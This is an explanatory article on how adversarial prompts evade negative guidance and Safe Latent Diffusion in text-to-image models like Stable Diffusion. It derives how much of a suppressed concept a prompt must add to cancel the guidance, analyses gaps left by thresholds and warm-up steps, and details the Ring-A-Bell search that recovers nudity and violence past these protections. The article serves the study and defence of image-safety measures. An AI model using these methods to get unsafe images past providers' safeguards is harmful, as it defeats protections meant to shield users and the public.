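# Adversarial prompts that evade negative guidance in text-to-image models

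## How does negative guidance keep an unsafe concept out of an image?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most research in this area, was trained on more than 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from the web. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), its developers chose not to remove the pictures that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. The model can therefore draw nudity and gore, and it sometimes does so when the prompt mentions neither. One remedy is negative guidance, which steers the picture away from an unwanted concept as it is generated, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). An adversarial prompt is a text, found by search or optimisation, that exploits the way this steering works to make a protected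 model draw the suppressed concept anyway.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder, CLIP, turns the prompt into a set of vectors, called the prompt embedding. A denoising network uses the prompt embedding to generate a latent.

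In training, the developers take the latent $z$ of a real image, add a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and have the network estimate that noise from $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the embedding $c$ of the caption. The network's error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2,$$

and training pushes it down over a very large number of images. The estimate $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$ is the noise prediction.

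Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent and the sampler subtracts part of it. This typically repeats about 50 times, and the decoder then expands the final latent into pixels. The prompt embedding enters at every step through the network's cross-attention layers, which let the words influence each region of the image. Negative guidance changes the image by changing the noise prediction at each step.

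### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained this way follows its prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to tighten the link. During training they blanked out the condition at random with some fixed probability, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a condition and without one. At sampling time the network makes both predictions, and the sampler extrapolates from one through the other:

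$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big].$$

Here $c_p$ is the prompt embedding, $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the unconditional prediction and $s_g$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans used a weight $w$, where $s_g = 1 + w$.) A scale of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction. Common pipelines default to 7.5, which multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions by 7.5.

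The bracket can be interpreted as the gradient of an imaginary classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy latent belongs with a given text is proportional to $p(z_t \mid c)/p(z_t)$, and the difference between the two noise predictions is proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of that ratio. Guidance therefore moves the latent towards images that the classifier would match to the prompt. Ho and Salimans note that real networks only estimate these quantities, so there may be no actual classifier whose gradient equals the bracket. The interpretation is still the right intuition, and it suggests that the sampler can also move the latent away from a text.

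### The negative prompt

The simplest negative guidance costs nothing extra. The sampler encodes a second text $c_S$, naming what the picture should not show, and puts its prediction in the place of the unconditional one:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, c_S) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)\big].$$

Negative guidance extrapolates from the unwanted concept through the prompt, which amplifies everything that distinguishes the prompt from that concept.

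Suppose a latent had only two numbers, one for rain and one for umbrellas. (Real latents have thousands of elements, and none of them stands for an object.) The unconditional prediction is $(0, 0)$. The prediction for the prompt "a street in the rain" is $(1, 0.4)$, since umbrellas tend to come with rainy streets, and the prediction for "umbrella" is $(0.2, 1)$. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives $(7.5, 3.0)$, which means a lot of rain and some umbrellas. With "umbrella" as the negative prompt, the result is $(6.2, -3.5)$. The umbrella element has changed sign, but the rain element has also dropped, even though the negative prompt named only umbrellas, because a negative prompt always shifts the whole prediction.

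### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues wanted the push without that side effect, and with a dial for its strength. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), keeps the unconditional prediction where it was and subtracts a separate safety term $\gamma$ inside the bracket:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big].$$

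The embedding $c_S$ now comes from the safety concept, a text of 20 terms including hate, violence, nudity, blood, drug use and cruelty. Schramowski and colleagues based it on the content policies of deployed image generators and used the same text for every kind of content they tested. The prediction $\epsilon(z_t, c_S)$ varies from step to step because it depends on the latent. Whoever runs the model can edit the text, but it stays the same whatever the user types, and the attacks exploit this.

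The factor $\mu$ decides, element by element, how much of the push to apply. It compares the prompt's prediction with the safety concept's:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{where } \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere,} \end{cases} \qquad \phi = s_S\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)\big].$$

SLD leaves an element unchanged if the prompt's value exceeds the safety concept's by at least the threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise, it pushes the element away from the safety concept, with a strength that grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1.

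This strength should be $\min(1, |\phi|)$, although the published paper prints it as $\max(1, |\phi|)$. With the safety scale $s_S$ in the hundreds or thousands, a maximum would let the factor run into the hundreds, but Schramowski and colleagues describe clipping it to avoid image artefacts and note that a larger $s_S$ only sets more elements to 1. They name a pipeline in Hugging Face's diffusers library as their implementation, and MindSpore Lab's port of it, *Safe Stable Diffusion*, caps the factor at 1 and sets it to zero at or above the threshold.

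With such large scales, the cap makes $\mu$ close to an on-off switch. At $s_S = 1000$, a gap of one thousandth brings it to full strength. In the toy example, with that scale and a threshold of 0.01, safety guidance leaves the rain element unchanged because the prompt's 1 exceeds the safety concept's 0.2 by far more than the threshold. The umbrella element gets the full push. The result is $(7.5, -4.5)$, which keeps all of the rain and pushes the umbrellas out.

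Two further adjustments govern timing. For a number of warm-up steps $\delta$ SLD computes $\gamma$ but does not apply it, so that the overall composition can form first. It also keeps a running average $\nu$ of past pushes, the momentum, and adds a share of it to each new one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big] + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1 - \beta_m)\,\gamma_t.$$

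Momentum starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up, so the correction after the warm-up is stronger for an image that has been heading towards the unwanted concept from the start. If an element receives the same push at every step, the total correction settles at $1/(1 - s_m)$ times that push, which is about 1.4 times at a momentum scale of 0.3 and twice at 0.5, so the total can exceed the push that the cap on $\mu$ allows.

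Schramowski and colleagues packaged these settings into four strengths.

| Strength | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | Momentum decay $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The library's default setting is Medium. Schramowski and colleagues report that Weak removes superficial blood spatter but may leave nudity in an oil painting. Medium, they say, tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini, and the two higher settings add progressively more clothing.

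Unlike the other settings, Max has no warm-up, and its threshold of 1.0 spares almost no element, so it subtracts nearly all of the safety concept's direction from the first step. In the toy example, leaving momentum aside, Max gives $(6.0, -4.5)$, which again weakens the rain, much as the negative prompt did. Schramowski and colleagues noticed the same similarity in their images. They objected that negative prompts lack fine control, and that a provider who used the negative prompt slot for safety would take a useful tool away from users. SLD leaves that slot free, but it needs three noise predictions per step, where ordinary guidance needs two.

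These methods need a sampler with an explicit guidance step, which some newer models lack. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), few-step models such as SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell learn to reproduce the guided result in a single forward pass, which leaves no guidance step at which to add a negative prompt or SLD's term.

### Changing the weights instead

The main alternative is to alter the model itself, and Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is the standard example. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) applied negative guidance during training instead of sampling. Given only a short text naming the concept $c$, a frozen copy of the original model computed a negatively guided target, $\epsilon(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$, where $\eta$ sets the strength. They then fine-tuned a second copy for 1,000 small steps until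 its ordinary prediction for $c$ matched that target, so that a request for the concept steers the model away from it without any change to the sampler. Tuning only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) suppressed an artist's style mainly where the prompt named the artist. Tuning the other layers (ESD-u) weakened a concept whether or not the prompt named it, and they preferred this for nudity because many prompts that lead to nudity never mention it. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that erasure does some damage to neighbouring concepts, chiefly when the erased concept is a large one such as a whole class of objects. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses ESD as a baseline, and *Haste Makes Waste?* describes its training loss as the main erasing term in many later methods. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025)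 group such fine-tuning with methods that compute the new weights directly by solving an equation, and put SLD in a separate family that intervenes only at inference.

### Who the attacker is

Gandikota and colleagues edited the model's weights because anyone who runs the sampling code can turn off a safeguard built into it. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, for example, lists the value of a setting that disables SLD's safety guidance entirely, so a person who has downloaded the model doesn't need an adversarial prompt to evade it.

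When a provider keeps the model on its own machines and offers only a text box, users have black-box access as Zhang and colleagues define it, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's inner workings. The provider can run negative guidance on every request, and the user cannot turn it off. In this setting, a prompt that gets past the guidance is useful to an attacker, so the provider needs to know how many such prompts there are and how hard they are to find.

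An attacker with the text encoder has more access than someone who can only submit prompts, but less than someone with a full copy of the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a frozen CLIP text encoder that OpenAI has published separately, so anyone can compute the embeddings of any prompts on their own computer and compare them. This attacker has no access to the provider's denoising network and may send the service only a handful of finished prompts. Rate limits and monitoring of failed requests are therefore less effective here than against someone who finds prompts by repeatedly querying the service.

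White-box access means that the attacker can read the protected model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute how each small change to a prompt changes the noise prediction. This is a slightly artificial setting for a model protected by guidance, since such an attacker could remove the guidance instead. White-box attacks on guided models are still useful because they approximate the worst case for the provider, and because a prompt found on a private copy may also work on somebody else's hosted one. White-box access is the natural threat to a model whose weights were edited, because the attacker cannot simply turn the protection off. Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that nobody could circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights, and later attacks tested that claim.

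Stable Diffusion ships with an output checker, a classifier that inspects the finished image and returns a black one if it finds something objectionable. The checker is separate from negative guidance and does not affect how the image is generated, so it may still block an image whose prompt evaded the guidance. Schramowski and colleagues recommend using both for sensitive audiences. They also found that, at the time of their study, the public site lexica.art was generating images the checker would have withheld, apparently without restriction.

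### I2P and the original results

Testing negative guidance requires a set of prompts and a way to judge the images they produce. Schramowski and colleagues built a prompt set called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched lexica.art for 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each keyword. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained. Ordinary Stable Diffusion users wrote these prompts, and most look harmless. A standard toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5 per cent of them, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss most of the prompts that lead to inappropriate images.

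Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for every prompt, about 47,000 for each configuration, and reported the share that either of two automatic detectors flagged as inappropriate. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, though only exposed genitals counted in the SLD experiments. Q16, which covers other inappropriate content, is a classifier trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated on a scale from immoral to moral. It flags images that resemble the low-rated ones.

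| I2P prompts | No guidance (SD 1.4) | Negative prompt | SLD Weak | SLD Medium | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Shocking images | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| All seven categories | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

This was a strong result for 2022 and 2023. The method needed no training, and at Max it removed more than three quarters of the flagged images. Filtering the training data was less effective. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had screened out sexual images before training, still produced flagged images in 29 per cent of its attempts in the sexual category. Guidance reduced image quality only slightly. FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 14.4 without guidance to 18.8 at Max, but human raters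 judged the guided image as good as the unguided one or better in about 63 per cent of comparisons.

In the table, SLD reduces inappropriate images more than a plain negative prompt does only at its Strong and Max settings, although Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompting mitigates worse than SLD in general. The negative prompt did much better than Weak and about as well as Medium, the default, with 18 per cent of images inappropriate against Medium's 19 per cent. Medium does keep the picture closer to the original.

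The detectors make low rates hard to measure. Q16 tends to flag too many images, and Schramowski and colleagues estimate that its false alarm rate is roughly equal to the rates measured for Max. If so, the remaining 9 per cent is mostly false alarms and Max lets very little through. This estimate depends on their assumption about what the flagged images show, so the 9 per cent is best read as an upper bound on the true rate, which nobody has measured precisely.

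Averages also hide the worst cases. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the share of inappropriate images in the worst batch of ten that a user would get from trying 25 I2P prompts. It was 96 per cent without guidance and still 60 per cent at Max, with a wide spread. False alarms inflate a maximum even more than an average, but the gap between the 9 per cent average at Max and the 60 per cent maximum suggests that the failures are concentrated on particular prompts.

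Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They asked for pictures of a "body" from each of 50 countries, and without guidance an average of 35 per cent of the images contained nudity, rising to more than 75 per cent for Japan. With SLD at Strong, the average fell to about 9 per cent and Japan's share to 12. Yet the countries with the most nudity before still tended to have the most afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52), because guidance had weakened the association in the images without removing it from the model's weights.

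The I2P prompts weren't written to defeat SLD, so the table above is limited evidence of how well SLD resists an attacker. Studies of adversarial prompts search for prompts that evade a model's protection and report the evasion rate, the share of tested prompts that yield an image a detector labels unsafe. Papers also call this the attack success rate or the failure rate. It counts prompts, whereas the table counts images. Studies also differ in how many images they generate per prompt and in what the detector must find, so their rates are seldom directly comparable. Even protections with the same name can vary. When Gandikota and colleagues compared SLD with their own method, they replaced SLD's 20-term safety concept with the one concept they wanted to remove.

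## Why can a prompt get past guidance tied to one fixed concept?

A guided sampler combines a prediction for the user's prompt with a prediction for the safety concept. The user controls only the first, because the provider chooses the concept's text and the rule for subtracting it before any prompt arrives. At each step, the subtraction produces a push of limited size in roughly one direction. A prompt can get past it by calling for more of the concept than the push removes, or by leading the model to the unwanted content along a direction that the push barely affects.

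### How much of the concept a prompt must add

The following derivation is this reference's own, and it uses only the formulas for classifier-free guidance, the negative prompt and SLD. Let $e_0$, $e_S$ and $e_p$ stand for the unconditional prediction, the safety concept's prediction and the prompt's prediction at one step, and let $s$ be the guidance scale. Suppose the prompt would draw the unwanted concept if no negative guidance were running. Ordinary classifier-free guidance would then produce $e_0 + s(e_p - e_0)$. A different prompt, with prediction $e'$, cancels the protection completely if the guided sampler produces that same value for it. With a negative prompt, this requires

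$$e_S + s(e' - e_S) = e_0 + s(e_p - e_0),$$

and solving for $e'$ gives

$$e' = e_p + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)(e_S - e_0).$$

The difference $e_S - e_0$ is what the safety concept adds to an unconditional prediction. The new prompt must add nearly all of this difference back, on top of the original prompt's own contribution.

For SLD, two simplifications keep the algebra short: the factor $\mu$ equals 1 in every element, and there is no momentum. The sampler then produces $e_0 + s(e' - e_S)$, and the condition becomes

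$$e' = e_p + (e_S - e_0).$$

Suppose a prediction has two elements, one for the unwanted concept and one for everything else in the picture. Let the guidance scale be $s = 7.5$, the unconditional prediction $e_0 = (0, 0)$, the unwanted concept's prediction $e_S = (1, 0)$ and the prompt's prediction $e_p = (1, 0.3)$. Without negative guidance, the concept element of the guided prediction is 7.5. A negative prompt reduces it to 1 and leaves the other element at 2.25. To bring the concept element back to 7.5, a new prompt's prediction needs a concept element of $1 + (1 - 1/7.5) \approx 1.87$, or 2.0 under simplified SLD.

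| Prompt's concept component | No negative guidance | Negative prompt | Simplified SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 11.25 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| 1.87 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 2.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The values rise steeply down the last two columns because the guidance scale multiplies the amount by which the prompt's component exceeds that of the safety concept. Each additional 0.1 in the prompt's component adds 0.75 to the output. An attacker therefore does not need the full 1.87, since a component of 1.5 already recovers more than 60 per cent of the original strength under a negative prompt.

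*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) derives the guidance needed to sample ordinary images minus those that contain an unwanted concept. By Bayes' rule, the push away from the concept should be the usual difference $e_S - e_0$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the unfinished image belongs to the concept. This factor is close to zero for an unrelated image and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A negative prompt replaces it with a constant, so in theory a prompt that steers strongly enough toward the concept can overpower the push away from it.

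Koulischer and colleagues tested this on one-dimensional mixtures of bell curves, where they could compute $p$ exactly. The constant push failed completely to reproduce the permitted part of the distribution, while the variable one matched ordinary guidance towards it. They warn that the constant push may not fail as badly in spaces with many dimensions. An unlimited push is also hard to use in practice. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out that $p/(1-p)$ magnifies small errors when $p$ is near 1, so implementers cap it, and a strong enough prompt could in principle exceed the capped push.

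### Matching the concept without exceeding it

In the top row of the table, where the prompt matches the safety concept exactly, simplified SLD leaves nothing of the concept, but a negative prompt leaves 1.0. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. They define the gap $\delta = \|e_p - e_S\|$ and prove that the guided prediction is exactly $s\delta$ away from $e_S$. As the gap closes, the guided prediction approaches $e_S$, the model's prediction for the concept the provider wants to suppress. They call this guidance collapse.

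At that point the picture follows the concept at a guidance scale of 1, so the concept still has a weak influence. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) prompted for photographs of ten everyday things, such as a church and a golf ball, while a negative prompt suppressed the same thing. The prompts simply named the object, without any search for adversarial wording. An image classifier still recognised the object in 28.6 per cent of the pictures, compared with 77.9 per cent for the unprotected model and 0.2 per cent for ESD, which edits the model's weights. Pham and colleagues count the negative prompt as effective when the prompt names the concept, but that is generous for French horns, which the classifier recognised in 62.4 per cent of pictures.

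Jain and colleagues propose starting from $e_0$ instead of $e_S$ and keeping the rest of the formula, so that a collapse gives the unconditional prediction. This is the same rule as simplified SLD. They tested it on three sets of 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts without using the protected model. The evasion rates were 4, 11 and 12 per cent, down from 18, 28 and 35 per cent with a standard negative prompt.

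In the worked example, the change of starting point only raises the threshold for a complete offset from 1.87 to 2.0, which would barely affect a prompt with a large excess. The size of the drop therefore suggests that many of the successful prompts had little or no excess and relied on the fallback. The prompts that still worked after the change must have relied on something else.

### Going round the concept

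Subtracting any multiple of $e_S - e_0$ from a prediction leaves every component orthogonal to that direction unchanged. Choi and colleagues estimate how much of an unwanted concept an image contains by taking the inner product of the prompt's prediction with $e_S - e_0$ and adding a term that does not depend on the prompt. A prompt whose prediction is orthogonal to $e_S - e_0$ therefore adds nothing to the score, even if the finished image shows the concept.

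Suppose a provider wants no rain gear in its pictures but writes a safety concept that mentions only umbrellas. Let the first element stand for umbrellas and the second for raincoats, with $e_0 = (0, 0)$ as before. Raincoats occasionally appear near umbrellas, so $e_S = (1, 0.05)$. A prompt for a raincoat gives $(0, 1)$. Without negative guidance, the raincoat element would be 7.5. The negative prompt reduces it to about 7.2, and simplified SLD to about 7.1. The negative prompt also moves the umbrella element to $-6.5$, so almost all of its effect is on umbrellas, which the prompt didn't ask for.

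Koulischer and colleagues identify this misplaced repulsion as a general flaw. Guidance towards a concept rightly grows stronger the further the image is from it. Reversing the sign keeps that pattern, so the repulsion is strongest when the image is already far from the concept and needs it least. Increasing the strength doesn't help much. Doubling it in simplified SLD lowers the raincoat element only from 7.1 to 6.75, but drives the umbrella element to $-15$.

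A longer guidance text leaves fewer subjects uncovered for a prompt to exploit, but its effect on each subject may be easier to outweigh. The whole text yields one prediction per step, and the prediction from a list of 20 subjects may well contain less of each subject than the prediction from a text about that subject alone. If the concept component of $e_S$ were 0.4 instead of 1, the original prompt from the worked example would give a guided concept component of 4.9 under a negative prompt, even without an attack. A prompt with a concept component of 1.35 would offset the guidance completely.

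The published results fit that trade-off, though they don't establish it. Violence is a broad subject, and when Jain and colleagues used the negative prompt "violence, blood", 94.8 per cent of Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts still worked, against 99.6 per cent with no protection. Choi and colleagues used five words that were more concrete, covering bleeding, weapons and wounds, and the rate on three overlapping sets was between 63 and 76 per cent. With SLD at Max, which has a wide safety concept, the rate was 40 per cent in the tests by Jain and colleagues. The two groups' set-ups differ, and Jain and colleagues call the violence detector noisy.

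For nudity the order reverses, and the negative prompt does better than SLD at Max. With a negative prompt of seven sexual terms, Choi and colleagues found that 17 to 21 per cent of the images from Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts were unsafe, compared with 69 to 80 per cent for SLD at Max. Max subtracts almost the same thing as a negative prompt does, so the arithmetic alone doesn't easily explain the difference. If SLD ran with its default text, dilution is a plausible cause, because only a few of that text's 20 terms concern nudity. The size of the effect is unclear, since the figures that Jain and colleagues report for the same attack put Max only a few points behind the negative prompt.

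### What the threshold leaves unguarded

The most important detail missing from simplified SLD is the threshold. SLD checks the signed difference between the prompt and the safety concept, and applies no push to any element where the prompt is ahead by at least the threshold. At Medium, a prompt with a concept component of 1.02 therefore receives no push and comes out at 7.65, whereas simplified SLD would require a component of 2.0 to offset the push completely. At Max, where the threshold is 1.0, the push continues until the component reaches 2.0.

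(An exact tie is an oddity. The strength of the push grows from zero with the size of the gap, so when the two predictions are identical SLD subtracts nothing, but real predictions will seldom agree closely enough for this to matter.)

When noise predictions are negative, the test works the other way. Suppose the safety concept's element is $-1$ and the prompt's is also close to $-1$. If the prompt goes further in the same direction, say to $-1.5$, the difference is $-0.5$, which is below all of the thresholds, so the push stays on. Once momentum has built up fully, completely offsetting the push takes a value of roughly $-2.4$ at Medium and $-3$ at Strong and Max, instead of $-2$. Full SLD is therefore much easier to outweigh than the simplified version in some elements and harder in others.

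This asymmetry fits poorly with the derivation by Koulischer and colleagues, which calls for the strongest push where the concept is most present. In the positive elements, SLD's rule removes the push at just that point. Schramowski and colleagues recommend small thresholds because they want to change the picture as little as possible, but this weakens protection against attacks. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, SLD's Medium setting let through between 93 and 96 per cent of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, while the model without any protection let through between 90 and 93 per cent. The threshold cannot fully explain that result, because Medium also has a warm-up and a safety concept that covers many subjects.

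### What the warm-up leaves unguarded

In its Medium configuration, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) has a warm-up period that turns off safety guidance for the first fifth of the denoising steps, so the prompt alone has already set the image's composition when the guidance begins.

Guidance may have achieved little in those early steps anyway. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a negative prompt takes effect only after the positive prompt has produced the unwanted content, which it then deletes by cancelling the positive prompt's contribution in the latent. Before that point, a negative prompt has little to cancel and can even generate the content it is meant to remove. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025), summarising the same research, describes this as an "Inducing Effect", which occurs when the negative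 prompt pulls towards the unwanted content more strongly than the positive prompt does.

However, the same research found that successive noise predictions are highly correlated, so an image that starts in one direction tends to continue in it. A prompt that firmly establishes the unwanted content during the warm-up therefore leaves more for the later guidance to undo. Schramowski and colleagues designed momentum for this situation. In their illustrated example, which used an ordinary prompt rather than an adversarial one, clothing appears at earlier steps as the setting gets stronger. At Max, which has no warm-up, they saw no inappropriate image at any step.

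### The concept is still in the weights

A prompt can only recover what the network can still draw. Negative guidance leaves that ability intact and depends on it, because a model that had never seen an umbrella could not steer away from one. Schramowski and colleagues note that SLD works only because the model learned what inappropriate pictures look like.

Pham and colleagues showed that a model can still produce a concept that guidance suppresses. Without changing the network, they used a few example pictures of the concept to learn a new "word" for it, a vector inserted in place of a word's embedding. Under a negative prompt, this raised the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the ten everyday objects from 28.6 to 76.2 per cent. Under SLD at Medium, the share rose from 23.0 to 79.5 per cent, about the level of the unprotected model. The ordinary way of learning such a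 vector failed against both protections. The method worked only when they trained the vector to cancel the guidance, which amounts to solving the offset condition numerically.

The learned vectors seem mostly to retrieve concepts already held in the model's weights, rather than bring them in from outside. Pham and colleagues tested this by trying the ordinary method of learning a vector on concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data, and then on two small models of handwritten digits, one of which was trained without a particular digit. In both experiments, the method worked much worse for the missing concept.

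They also found that SLD at Max was the hardest protection to circumvent, but that it could change the subject of the picture entirely. Stronger guidance is generally harder for a prompt to outweigh, but it also alters harmless images. For example, Jain and colleagues measured an FID of 28.8 for Max, compared with 16.7 without guidance.

### Where the arithmetic stops

The offset condition applies to one sampling step. All three predictions depend on the latent, which changes as the image forms, so a fixed prompt would have to meet the condition at each of about 50 steps. If it did, the guided sampler would produce the same image as the unguided run from the same starting noise. But an attacker only needs an image that contains the concept, so a prompt can miss the condition at many steps and still succeed.

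The two-dimensional example is also simplified. In a real latent, the concept's direction is spread over thousands of elements and changes from step to step. The prediction for the safety concept also depends on what is already in the image. Once a raincoat has begun to take shape, the network's prediction for "umbrella" may shift, and the guidance may start to affect the raincoat too. This makes evading the guidance less reliable than the example suggests, but the formulas can't be used to calculate by how much.

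The most serious gap is between the network's predictions and text. A prompt cannot specify "1.87 times the concept", because the prediction is not proportional to the strength of the wording, and repeating or stacking words does not scale it predictably. Pham and colleagues' vectors show that some input to the network cancels the guidance, but a text box accepts only words, and the embeddings of real prompts are a small part of everything the network could receive. There may be no prompt that produces the value the algebra requires, and only a search can settle whether one exists.

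### What each route predicts

If a prompt works by outweighing, its prediction should have a larger component along $e_S - e_0$ than the safety concept does. The evasion rate should fall when the provider strengthens the push or rewrites the text to focus on the one concept. A prompt that an attacker found against a weak setting should often fail at a stronger one. Without guidance, the same prompt should produce an exaggerated form of the concept, like the 14.0 in the table, and a monitor that measures alignment with the safety concept should easily detect it.

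A monitor based on the fixed concept should detect nothing unusual in a prompt that avoids that concept. Strengthening the guidance with the same concept text should do little to stop the prompt until image quality deteriorates. Adding the missing content to the safety concept should stop it, at least until the attacker finds another gap. A defence that blocks many directions at once should do better than one that blocks a single direction more strongly.

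If a prompt succeeds by matching, the collapse that Jain and colleagues describe, the signs should be different. The prompt's prediction should be very close to the safety concept's, and the prompt should succeed much less often when the sampler falls back to the unconditional prediction.

Jain and colleagues compared the gap $\delta$ at each step for harmless prompts and for one of the Ring-A-Bell nudity sets. The gap was below 1.0 at 39 per cent of steps for the adversarial prompts and at 10 per cent for the harmless ones, and on average it was smaller for the adversarial prompts throughout the run. This is evidence against going round as the main explanation for this set, because a prompt that goes round the safety concept should be far from it. The result fits matching best, as does the effect of changing the starting point. It doesn't rule out outweighing, since a prompt can exceed the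 concept and still be closer to it than an unrelated prompt is. In the worked example, the prompt that offsets a negative prompt lies about 0.9 from $e_S$, and the raincoat prompt about 1.4. The set also comes from a single attack, whose search pulls prompts towards the unwanted concept, so prompts found by other methods may behave differently.

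## How does searching with a concept vector find such prompts?

The offset condition describes the noise prediction an attacker needs, but doesn't show how to find words that produce it. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses only the text encoder to search for words whose prompt embedding contains an extra amount of the concept. The attack runs an image model only after the prompts are finished.

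### From paired sentences to a prompt

The attack starts with pairs of sentences that differ in one concept. For cars, a pair might be "a car on a stone bridge" and "a stone bridge". Hsu and colleagues had ChatGPT write such pairs, telling it to keep most of the words the same. They passed both sentences of each pair through the text encoder $f$, subtracted one embedding from the other, and averaged over all $N$ pairs to get the concept vector:

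$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{\text{with}}) - f(P_i^{\text{without}})\right].$$

The averaging matters because a single difference also reflects other details of the sentence it came from. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for cars and one for evening light. If one pair gives a difference of $(0.9, 0.2)$ and another gives $(1.1, -0.2)$, the average is $(1, 0)$, and the evening-light components cancel out.

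Next, the attacker adds a multiple $\eta$ of this vector to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$. If "a quiet street at dusk" has the embedding $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $\eta$ is 2, the target is $(2.2, 0.8)$, which has the same dusk component but a much larger car component.

No text need have exactly that embedding, so the last step is to find the string of $K$ tokens (words or pieces of words) that comes closest:

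$$\min_{\hat P}\ \big\|f(\hat P) - \big(f(P) + \eta\,\hat c\big)\big\|^2.$$

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so there are far too many possible strings to try them all. Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random strings, keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. In the toy example, the algorithm would keep a string with the embedding $(1.9, 0.7)$ over one with the embedding $(0.3, 0.8)$, because the first has a squared distance of 0.10 from the target and the second has 3.61. The string it finds doesn't have to contain the word "car" or make sense as English.

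Hsu and colleagues tried the method on cars with ESD, the weight-edited model. Ordinary prompts about cars produced pictures without cars, and the prompts found by the search brought the cars back. They published only example pictures for this test, with no success rate.

The objective includes neither the safety concept nor the denoising network, so the attacker can use the same prompts against every protection. Its weakness is that it is only indirectly linked to the finished image. An embedding that contains more of the car concept usually leads the network to a noise prediction that also contains more of it, but the search cannot check whether the increase is enough to offset the negative guidance.

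### Results on guided models

Hsu and colleagues chose 95 I2P prompts for which more than half of the recorded images contained nudity, and 250 violence prompts labeled harmful in I2P. They ran each original prompt and its Ring-A-Bell version once, with a fixed random seed. They used NudeNet to classify the images from the nudity prompts and Q16 for those from the violence prompts. They counted exposed breasts as nudity, unlike in the original SLD experiments, so the rates here are not comparable with those in the earlier I2P table.

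| Evasion rate, one image per prompt | No protection | Negative prompt | SLD Medium | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, original prompts | 52.63% | 4.21% | 30.53% | 12.63% | 2.11% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 93.68% | 34.74% | 91.58% | 61.05% | 42.11% |
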